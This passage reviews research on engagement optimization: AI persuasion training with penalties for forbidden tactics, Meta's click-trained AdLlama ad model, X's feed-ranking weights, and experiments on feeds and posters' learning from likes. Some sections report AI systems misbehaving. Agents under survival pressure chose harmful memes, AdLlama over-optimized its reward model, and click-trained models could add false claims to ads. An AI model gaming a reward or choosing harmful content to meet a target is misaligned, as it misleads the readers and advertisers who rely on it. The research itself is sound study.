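Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic worked better. Since the sceptical juror's belief could rise by at most 0.9, three tactics would cancel even a complete success. The penalty cut the use of forbidden tactics by more than half, but it also limited the improvement in persuasion to about 26% or 27%, compared with 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one under unrestricted training. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model improved both results.

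Penalties may reduce engagement less in other kinds of writing. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a system with one setting for making headlines more engaging and another for suppressing clickbait. With both on, the headlines stayed closer to the articles and still scored higher for engagement than the originals, though the score doesn't count clicks by actual readers.

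In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on real people's votes on about 400,000 Reddit comments. They counted a comment as successful if it scored at least 40% as high as the comment it answered. They then used the reward model to train six language models, once on ordinary chatbot conversations and once on Reddit discussions.

Factual accuracy fell in both versions, so the reward was enough to lower it even without Reddit text. Toxicity, however, fell for every model except Llama when Scott and Roberts trained on the chatbot conversations. Falcon-7B's toxicity score, for example, went from 0.068 to 0.038, but it rose to 0.078 when they applied the same reward to Reddit discussions. A reward from social media therefore doesn't make a model worse in every way, and its effect also depends on the training text.

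Models can also choose harmful content without any training on approval. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models picked memes to post in a simulated market where upvotes served as money. When told in the prompt that they had to reach a target to survive, they chose harmful memes 14.8 percentage points more often on average. For GPT-5.1, the share rose from 39% to 61%. The agents didn't know how the simulation calculated rewards, so they were acting on an expectation that offensive memes would earn upvotes. But in tournaments between agents, the ethical ones finished higher overall, so competition in that simulation didn't favour harm.

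### Meta's model trained on clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests alternative wordings for their ads. The tool's first version, released in November 2023, imitated rewritten advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained on click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

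The training data came from advertisers who had written several texts for otherwise identical advertisements, with the same picture, title and target audience. A difference in clicks was therefore evidence of which text worked better. The researchers formed about 7 million pairs of texts and trained a reward model to give the one with the higher click-through rate a higher score.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the better text only 57% of the time. Noise in the click counts helps explain this. Each text needed at least 2,000 views, but at a click rate of 3%, 2,000 views give only about 60 clicks. If two texts with that many views have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, chance will put them in the wrong order nearly 30% of the time. Even a weak predictor can push a model in a useful direction over millions of pairs.

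The researchers then used reinforcement learning to maximize

predicted performance − β × distance from the original model − α × length

where β and α set the size of the two penalties. The length penalty was there because the model tended to write too much. Even with both penalties, the predicted score kept rising after the text had begun to get worse, with irrelevant or repetitive passages. The researchers recognized this as over-optimization of the reward model. They chose an earlier version with the help of a second reward model and a small number of human ratings.

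In a ten-week test from February to April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either AdLlama or a model that only imitated good advertisements. The advertisers created about 640,000 versions of their ad texts.

| Outcome | Imitation model | AdLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate, adjusted for differences between advertisers | about 3.1% | about 3.3% |
| Click-through rate, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% |
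| Text versions per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 |
| Number of advertisements | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The adjusted gain of 6.7% amounts to about two extra clicks per thousand views. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to about twice the reported figure. Even a small gain is valuable to a company that sells as much advertising as Meta.

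Better writing may not be the only cause of the higher click-through rate. Advertisers with AdLlama also used more versions of each advertisement, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best. More versions mean a larger *n* for this best-of-*n* selection, which can raise the click-through rate even if the texts are no better on average. The experiment measured the combined effect, which is what matters to advertisers, but it doesn't show how much came from better writing and how much from having more versions.

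Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether AdLlama's advertisements were accurate or misleading, and they did not report sales, complaints or refunds. They acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. They list creativity and obedience to the advertiser's instructions as goals for later work, but not accuracy.

Training on clicks could plausibly produce false claims. Suppose advertisers who offer free delivery mention it and get more clicks. In the training data the claim is usually true, because a person who knew the business wrote it. The reward model learns only that the phrase predicts clicks. A language model trained on its scores could then add "free delivery" to an advertisement for a shop that charges for it, much as El and Zou's model added silicone to a watch case.

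Meta had some protection against this. The penalty for moving away from the original model limited how much AdLlama could change, and advertisers had to select each suggestion before it ran and could edit it. A careful shop owner would notice a false offer of free delivery, but might approve a vaguer exaggeration, especially if it brought in customers. Advertisers used AdLlama's suggestions more, which shows that they liked them, but they could have liked them for reasons other than accuracy.

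AdLlama also learned from a fixed set of older, human-written texts. It had a single round of training and never learned from reactions to its own advertisements. Jiang and colleagues propose repeated rounds as a next step, which would let the model adapt to new trends but would also let any drift build up.

Other advertising systems use broader rewards. *RELATE* (2026) combines the quality and variety of the text with conversion rates. This reward is closer to what advertisers want, but it doesn't measure whether the text is true. *Interactor* (2026), a system for search advertisements, checks for this directly by using a language model to compare each description with the page the advertisement links to. The model's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on more than 80% of a sample of 200 examples. Meta could run the same comparison on the 640,000 text versions from its experiment to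 find out whether the extra clicks came with extra false claims.

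## What feeds ranked by engagement amplify, and what happens when the ranking changes

A ranking algorithm can make a feed angrier even if nobody writes anything differently, whereas Meta's advertising model rewrote the advertisements themselves. X is the easiest large platform to study because the company has published much of its ranking code and researchers have compared its feed with a chronological one.

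### X's weights in late 2026

Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report on X's August 2026 code release, which included the weight of each predicted action and made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. X has kept adjusting the weights since then. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads every release with Claude's help, listed many of the weights as they stood in early December. For comparison, the software vendor PostEverywhere has tabulated the weights that Twitter published in April 2023.

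| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | – | 20 | 20 |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 | – | – |
| Copied link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" (in 2023, any negative feedback) | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

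A dash means the list for that date has no separate figure. If the ordinary reply weight is still 5, a reply now counts about seven times as much as a like. But when the viewer and the author follow each other, a reply counts 28 times as much as a like, roughly the same as all replies did in 2023.

Relative to likes, "not interested" counts less against a post now than it did in August. One certain "not interested" cancelled about 86 certain likes then and cancels about 79 now. Mick reports that the penalty has increased, and it did rise by about 5% in a week, but likes have also gained weight since August.

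The large weight on copied links can mislead too. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the total. A 0.1% chance that the viewer copies the link adds 0.02 points, the same as a 2.8% chance of a like. The large weight therefore doesn't by itself show that the algorithm is mainly designed to drive shares, a Business Insider reporter's view relayed by Social Media Today.

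To see what the changes do, suppose a viewer's feed has two candidate posts, a photo of a puppy and a jab at a politician. The probabilities below are invented, and the calculation ignores all other actions.

| | Puppy | Political jab |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 6% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.161 | 0.200 |
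| Score in December 2026, if the author doesn't follow the viewer back | 0.136 | −0.036 |
| Score in December 2026, if they follow each other | 0.286 | 0.564 |

In the last row, the jab gets 0.06 × 0.708 = 0.042 for likes and 0.04 × 20 = 0.800 for replies, and loses 0.005 × 55.72 = 0.279. With the 2023 weights, the jab outscores the puppy post regardless of who wrote the jab. With the new weights, it outscores the puppy post by a wide margin if a friend wrote it, and otherwise gets a negative score. In the August code, X compresses negative scores into a narrow range just above zero, below every post whose original score was positive.

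The friends' bonus was partly a response to complaints about ragebait. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and that angry replies had led people to see more ragebait. He said X had since given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which multiplies the reply term by four rather than 15 and leaves the other terms unchanged. This should help friends' posts compete with quarrels between strangers, but as the example shows, it gives the most help to friends' posts that start quarrels.

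X has also started labelling posts that fish for replies. It describes the label this way: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post". With this label, the score of the friend's jab would fall from 0.564 to −0.236. Mick thinks the rule is already in force but can't confirm it, because the public code lacks the final switch.

Another measure, which X calls "negativity", is in the code but turned off. It would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they got more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or unusually many link clicks. Penalizing reposts may be a mistake. In Epstein and colleagues' study of X users' values, reposts matched what users said they valued better than likes or replies did, so a post with a high repost rate could also be one that people wholeheartedly support.

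Several Slashdot readers pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether X runs the code it publishes. Even if it does, the weights alone don't determine what people see, because the predictions differ for every viewer and the supply of posts changes by the minute. Researchers have to collect real feeds to find out what people see.

### Engagement ranking against the clock

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the feeds of 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that copied the first ten tweets from their usual feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts that participant followed.

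Participants then rated all the tweets, about 20 each, in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also rated the ideological slant, whether the author was hostile to the other side, and whether the tweet made them think better or worse of each side.

The chronological feed helped control for users' choices of whom to follow. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but users might just follow emotional people. Both feeds drew on the same user's choices, so a difference between them had to come largely from the ranking. The chronological feed was also a realistic alternative, because Twitter let users switch to it.

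| Outcome | Engagement feed minus chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Sadness expressed by authors | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed by authors | +0.23 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of their own out-group | −0.17 |
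| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt, political tweets only | +0.37 |

A standard deviation (SD) measures how much the ratings vary within the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that a random tweet from the engagement feed seemed angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. For a difference of 0.24 SD, it would be about 57%. These percentages are rough because the real ratings used coarse scales, but the feeds overlapped a great deal.

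Readers felt more of all four emotions with the engagement feed. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tested its algorithms for whether users came back and that pleasant feelings would bring people back. The algorithm seems to have selected for emotional intensity in general, with anger increasing far more than the rest, especially in politics.

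This agrees with an earlier theory by the psychologist William Brady and colleagues, who argued that people pay special attention to prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional information, and that algorithms built to hold attention exploit this tendency. The audit supports the part about emotion, though it measured the results of the ranking, not the mental process behind them.

The main results don't depend entirely on how the participants read the tweets. The researchers had GPT-4 answer the same questions about the tweet authors' emotions, slant and hostility, and its answers led to results in the same direction. GPT-4 has biases and couldn't see images or linked pages, but those weaknesses differ from the participants'.

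The audit's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. In the audit, 53% of participants were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with a third and 43% of users in a 2020 national survey. Participants also read every tweet carefully because they were paid to, whereas ordinary users scroll past many.

The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed. People often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors may learn to write what it promotes. Both would make the two feeds more alike, so the audit may understate the effect of years of engagement ranking.

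### What users wanted to see

For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they rated the engagement feed's tweets slightly higher than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 SD, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower.

Twitter's own randomized tests had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform. So the algorithm raised the measure the company tracked while picking political tweets that users liked less than those a chronological feed would have shown them. This is the potato-chip problem again, but mostly limited to politics. On other subjects, the algorithm did no worse than the chronological feed, and perhaps a little better.

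Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by what users say they want, using the tweets they already had. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if the participant didn't mind either way and −1 if the participant didn't want more. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the 20 or so, breaking ties at random.

Tweets in this stated-preference feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the engagement feed, and more happiness. The feed was also less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. The reduction in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the other side.

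It helps to follow one imaginary reader, a Democrat. Her engagement feed has ten tweets:

- three from the left, two of which attack Republicans
- three from the right, two of which attack Democrats
- four that aren't political

Her chronological feed adds one civil tweet from each side and eight non-political ones. Asked about all 20 tweets, she wants all four from the left, none from the right and six of the non-political ones, so those ten make up her stated-preference feed. It has two hostile tweets instead of four, but both attack Republicans, and the feed no longer includes any tweets from Republicans that might answer them.

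The real shift was less extreme, but it went in this direction. It may also explain why Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the engagement feed and the gentler stated-preference feed in how tweets made readers feel about either party.

The participants may have had few better tweets to choose from. The engagement algorithm had selected about half of the tweets they saw, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. A reader who rejected three insults from Republicans might have welcomed a thoughtful tweet from one. X itself can choose from thousands of posts. This part of the study was also exploratory, whereas the researchers had preregistered their comparison of the engagement and chronological feeds.

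With only three possible scores, many tweets were tied, so the researchers tried a small change to the rule, ranking less hostile tweets higher when scores were equal. If the imaginary Democrat had wanted 14 tweets, for example, the rule could have dropped the two attacks on Republicans and still filled all ten places with tweets she wanted. In the real data, this version greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side. It worked because the researchers added a goal, reducing hostility, that wasn't in the readers' answers.

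Research on groups other than political parties has found the opposite pattern. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment by Agan and colleagues in which ranking by engagement favoured people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced this effect. Many people who favour their own group out of habit would rather not, once they think about it. Favouring one's own party may be different, because people can endorse it on reflection.

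X already uses one kind of stated preference, the "not interested" button, and its large weight gives users some control. The Knight First Amendment Institute made this point about the 2023 formula and argued that platforms should offer clearer controls. But a user who pressed the button on every attack against their own party and never on attacks against the other would train the feed much as the audit's participants did.

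### Values and replies

Epstein and colleagues also audited X's algorithm in their study of users' values, published in *PNAS* in August 2026. They found that the algorithm amplified posts expressing values at odds with users' own, and they traced part of the mismatch to replies. Replies hardly tracked users' values, so the part of a post's score that comes from predicted replies is nearly useless as evidence of what the viewer values.

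The algorithm affected Democrats more than Republicans, according to 404 Media's headline. One possible reason is that Democrats, unlike Republicans, tended to reply to posts that ran slightly against their values, so an algorithm that rewards replies will show them more of those posts.

That difference between the parties was tiny, though, and could easily be chance. Also, if conservative posts are more common on X or do better there for other reasons, Democrats will see more opposing values under almost any set of weights. To separate this from the effect of the reply weight, one could re-rank the same posts with that weight set to zero and check how much of the partisan difference disappears.

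Bier's admission is useful evidence because X's staff could see data that outside researchers can't. It supports the claim that replies spread ragebait, but it doesn't show how large the effect was or why it affected one party more. He was also defending the company by announcing that the problem was over.

### Switching the algorithm off in 2020

Audits compare posts, so to find out whether posts change people, researchers have to alter feeds for days or weeks and survey the users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 US election, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual algorithm. The samples included more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

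The chronological feed made people spend much less time on both platforms. It had no significant effect on their political knowledge, their opinions on issues, or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other.

Two companion experiments on Facebook also found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts, which cut the amount of political news people saw, and Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third.

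The samples were large enough that an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations (SD) would probably have shown up. In an experiment with two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is about 2/√*N* SD, where *N* is the total number of people. For 23,000 people, that is 0.013 SD, and adjusting for the answers people gave before the experiment reduces it further.

The chronological feed contained less uncivil content on Facebook, but on both platforms it also contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. If the drop in incivility made people less polarized and the other changes made them more so, the effects could have cancelled out.

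The algorithmic feed in the experiment may also have shown less misinformation than usual. Bagchi and colleagues argued in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, while the experiment was running. If so, the experiment compared a chronological feed with a temporarily improved algorithm, which may limit how far the result applies to other periods. It doesn't follow that the ordinary algorithm would have changed anyone's attitudes.

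### Moving hostile posts up and down

A more direct test is to move only the hostile posts in a feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science*. Michael Bernstein was the senior author of both this study and the audit of values. The researchers used a browser extension that rearranged the feed on each participant's own computer, so they didn't need X's permission.

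The experiment had 1,256 participants and took place during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model scored posts for partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others, while comparison groups kept their usual ranking.

Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts made them about two points warmer, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The researchers compared this with the change in the average American's feelings over roughly three years. They detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

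Two points on a 100-point scale is a small change for any one person. The comparison with three years, which makes the change sound larger, holds only if the effect lasts, and a ten-day experiment can't establish that. The experiment does establish that the ranking caused the effects, because the posts were on the same platform, the participants followed the same accounts as before, and the two changes in ranking had opposite effects.

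The Prosocial Ranking Challenge (2026) tested alternatives for much longer. It invited teams to design better ranking algorithms and used a browser extension to try them on real feeds. Over six months, with 9,386 users, the alternatives reduced polarization by 0.03 SD. If people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 points, the two-point change in the experiment on X is 0.1 SD, about three times as large.

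The difference in size is unsurprising. Piccardi and colleagues moved one kind of post as effectively as they could and measured the result within days. The challenge tested algorithms meant for everyday use over half a year, during which other news could also affect participants. A browser extension can't change what people see in a phone app, so participants who also used an app still saw the old feed there.

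An effect of 0.03 SD is close to the smallest that an experiment of that size can detect. With two equal groups of 4,693, the standard error is 0.021. If answers before and after the experiment had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers would reduce the standard error to 0.012, and 0.03 would be about two and a half standard errors. The same calculation for 1,256 people gives a standard error of 0.034, so the experiment on X could not have detected an effect as small as the challenge's.

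The challenge's effects on time spent were mixed. Companies might accept a less polarizing feed if it didn't reduce usage. They can't count on that in general from these results, but the results also don't show that usage must fall. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, the large drop in time spent came from removing personalized ranking altogether, a much cruder change.

### Switching it on is different from switching it off

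In the 2020 experiments, the researchers took away an algorithm that people had been using for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of introducing one in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Some users had previously been on the algorithmic feed and others on the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching in either direction.

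People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views on current issues became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, such as immigration and crime. They were also more critical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky favourably. People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change in the other direction.

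The accounts people followed help explain this. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news organizations. Users who switched it on began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching it off.

Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, five of which belong to conservative activists, and everyone posts equally often. Activists then write 5% of the posts in her chronological feed. If the algorithm shows her five more activists and she follows them all, activists will write about 9.5% of the posts when she returns to the chronological feed, because it includes every account she follows. Similarly, a person who has used the algorithm for years already follows accounts it showed her when an experiment begins.

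Milli and colleagues raised this problem about their own baseline, and it affects how we should interpret the 2020 results. Switching off the algorithm for three months shows what happens when people leave it, which could be quite different from the effect of having grown used to it. To measure the second effect on Facebook, researchers would have needed many users with no history of algorithmic ranking, and there were hardly any.

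The experiment covered one platform in one year, so it doesn't show that engagement ranking makes people more conservative in general. The same ranking method could favour the left on a platform where left-wing posts got the most engagement. Switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with.

### Why feeds change more than people do

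The figures from audits and field experiments measure different things, even though both are in standard deviations. In the audit, 0.47 SD is relative to the variation in how angry tweets are. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 0.03 SD is relative to the variation in how people feel about the other party. A new ranking can immediately change how angry the tweets in a feed are, but changing how people feel about the other party requires them to revise long-held views.

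Even the audit's question about the other party measured participants' reactions to particular tweets, not their settled attitudes. Participants said whether a tweet made them feel worse about that party. Someone could answer "somewhat worse" after every insulting tweet and still give the party the same low rating at the end of the month as at the beginning, because the tweets only confirmed what they already thought.

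The added exposure is also small. Milli and colleagues cite a study in which users saw an average of 30 tweets per session. If engagement ranking raised the share of hostile tweets from 10% to 15%, a user would see one or two more per session. An audit would easily find that 50% increase, but the user would also see about 25 other tweets and get political news from television, friends and the rest of the internet.

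The 2026 Bluesky experiment by Brady and colleagues dealt with part of this problem through its rules for participants. They had to log in twice a day, like, share or post something at least three times a week, and fill in a survey every Sunday. Otherwise they were to use Bluesky normally. Regular use ensures that people see the feed under study, and weekly surveys can show whether an effect builds up or fades. But the results describe fairly diligent users, and someone who opens the app twice a month would see much less of the feed.

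Results also depend on what researchers change. Replacing an algorithm with a chronological feed alters dozens of things at once, some of which may have opposite effects. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they suspected of causing hostility, and they found an effect with a sample about a twentieth the size of the Facebook study's. This is good evidence that hostile posts affect feelings. But we can't infer from it how much of the hostility people already feel came from engagement ranking, because the extension didn't reproduce the difference between an engagement feed and a chronological one.

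Finally, all these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone else's stayed the same, so people who post had no reason to write differently. They might if a platform changed the ranking for everyone, but an experiment that randomizes individual users can't measure this, because its control and treatment groups draw on the same supply of posts. The small effects are therefore good estimates of what one person can expect from changing their own feed, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if X changed everyone's.

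## How people who post adapt to what is rewarded

People can see which of their posts did well, even if they know nothing about how the platform ranks posts. Part of the drift on social media could come from people learning from likes, without any program that writes posts or is trained on approval. The simplest thing they could learn is to post more often.

### Likes and the timing of posts

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) compares posting to pressing the lever in a Skinner box, a cage in which an animal gets food for each press. Animals press faster when food comes at a higher rate, because they miss more food with each pause. If likes work like food, people who have been getting many likes should leave shorter gaps between posts.

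In their model, the net reward of a post made after a gap of length τ is

δ = *R* − *C*/τ − *R̄*τ

Here *R* is the number of likes, *C* is the effort posting takes this person, and *R̄* is their running estimate of the average reward. Posting in quick succession makes the effort term *C*/τ large. Waiting makes *R̄*τ large, which represents the likes the person could have been collecting. The sum of these two terms is smallest when τ = √(*C*/*R̄*), so if the average reward quadruples, the best gap halves. The simulated person varies their gaps a little at random, keeps moving in whichever direction worked better, and adjusts *R̄* as they go, without solving this equation.

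The researchers fitted the model to about 850,000 Instagram posts by 2,039 people and about 190,000 posts from three forums on fashion and gardening. The model described roughly 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which each person posts at a steady average rate. When the estimated reward was high, gaps between posts were about 18% (eight hours) shorter on Instagram and 8% to 18% shorter on the forums.

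A good holiday could lead someone to post more often and also get more likes, so the researchers also ran an experiment. In a 25-minute session, 176 people posted memes as often as they wanted to what they believed was an audience. The researchers made up the likes, giving each post 0 to 9 in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 20%.

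The Instagram users had entered a photography contest in 2014, when Instagram's main feed was still chronological, so people there were responding to likes before engagement determined the order of that feed. But the model covers only when people post, and someone can post more often without changing what they post.

### Likes and outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognize moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They then ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and half about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

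When likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. This estimate controls for how much the user tweeted, how outraged they had been that week, and how many likes and shares their other tweets received. Someone who writes ten outraged tweets a day would write one extra every three to five days. The effect doesn't automatically compound, since feedback would have to double again to produce another rise of 2% to 3%. But the effect was smaller for users with a longer history on Twitter, who may have done most of their learning before the study began.

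News that enrages a user and her followers on Monday may still enrage them on Tuesday, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. The result held up when the researchers accounted for events on particular days, but they don't claim these data establish a cause.

The researchers ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their "new" network. Then, 30 times in a row, they chose one of two ready-made political tweets to post, one outraged and one neutral, and saw how many likes it got. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average, and participants chose it more and more often. The 12 tweets also affected their choices. In the very first round, before receiving any likes, participants who had seen mostly outrage chose the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen only neutral tweets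 favoured the neutral one.

In the second experiment, the participants who had seen neutral tweets got more likes for neutral choices, and they learned to make those choices at least as readily as the others learned to choose outrage. People seem to learn whichever behavior is rewarded. However, the researchers supplied the tweets and gave participants an incentive to collect likes, so the experiment is a good test of whether people can learn what a network rewards, but a poor test of how many would change what they say under their own name.

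In *How Politicians Learn from Citizens’ Feedback*, Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens analysed 1.5 million tweets by Spanish members of parliament and found that the politicians gave more attention to issues that had brought them positive feedback. Women got more positive feedback than men for writing about gender issues, so if both followed their feedback, they would end up writing about different issues.

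Whether such learning leads to hostility depends on who gives the likes. In *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025), negative partisan tweets got about 3.2 times as many likes as positive ones. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* reports that US senators got more likes for dismissing their opponents than for engaging with them. A sample of the wider public, if anything, preferred the tweets that engaged with opponents, so senators who learn from likes are learning what a minority prefers.

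Attention can evidently also reward contact between parties. *From Attention to Dialogue* (2026) found that US legislators whose posts to or about the other party drew a lot of attention mentioned that party slightly more in the following weeks, by 2.2% for Republicans and 1.3% for Democrats. But Republicans' uncivil replies to Democrats got 18% more engagement than their civil ones.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

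In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented this as good for users' well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents that give a fall in comments, likes and reshares as a second motive.

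Facebook measured success in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the system rewarded divisiveness. His example was "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", a BuzzFeed post that had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of those counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform.

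European parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had gone from 50% negative posts to 80%, explicitly because of the change. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". The account in the earlier example, whose divisive posts had a 1.5-fold advantage, would need between three and four rounds of copying successful posts to go from 50% to 80%. A party's staff can make the same shift in an afternoon, because they can work out what the score rewards without waiting for trial and error.

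These people had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13%, and it suits a party to blame an algorithm for its negativity. A Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) compared the complaints with data from the Polish analytics firm Sotrender. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be widely shared, whereas a mix had done well before. But the opposition party Civic Platform had turned negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. So the data support the parties' claim that Facebook rewarded negativity, but not their claim that this made them more negative. But Sotrender looked only at official pages, and parties could leave the attacks to other accounts.

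Facebook later undid parts of the change. In spring 2020, it stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend this to other topics if it reduced engagement by much. Facebook also lowered the weight of the angry emoji in steps, from 5 to zero by October 2020. The social media chief of the far-right Confederation party spoke of a "hate algorithm" that suited his party well, and the party told the Post it had hardly noticed the emoji's lower weight. That may be because angry readers can comment instead of pressing the emoji. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

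The company replied that partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before it existed, and that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions". Zuckerberg said it was illogical to think Facebook pushed angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads next to it. Neither point addresses the parties' complaint about what the formula gave them an incentive to post.

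### Separating taste, ranking and learning

A poster and a ranking algorithm optimize at the same time, and each changes what the other responds to. If readers are 1.2 times as likely to like a divisive post when they see it, and the algorithm shows divisive posts to 1.25 times as many people, divisive posts get 1.5 times as many likes as other posts (1.2 × 1.25). An operator who goes by the number of likes would do the same thing whether the whole difference came from readers' taste or from the algorithm.

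With the full advantage of 1.5, the divisive share of the imaginary account's posts rises from 20% to about 65% in five rounds. With the readers' taste alone, it rises to about 38%, so in this example the account would still drift without the algorithm, but much more slowly.

| Study design | What it can isolate | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking users' likes and later posts, as with Lindström and colleagues' Instagram data | Whether behaviour follows feedback | Learning from outside events, or taste from ranking |
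| Assigning likes in a mock network, as Brady and colleagues did | The poster's learning | How strong the effect is on a real platform |
| Re-ranking some readers' feeds | The effect of ranking on readers | Posters' responses, since their audience barely changes |
| Comparing posts before and after a platform-wide change | The combined result | Any of the three from the others, or from the politics of the time |
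| Interviewing posters | What they believe the platform rewards | Whether they are right |

Facebook's 2018 algorithm change belongs in the fourth and fifth rows. A study of local US parties after the change, covered in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, belongs in the same rows. The researchers said they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

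Experiments with randomized feeds can help show whether ranking changes what users are willing to share. In one such experiment, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users with randomized feeds shared fewer toxic posts. The study attributes the drop mostly to users viewing fewer posts and less to a change in their willingness to share toxic ones, especially among the most toxic users.

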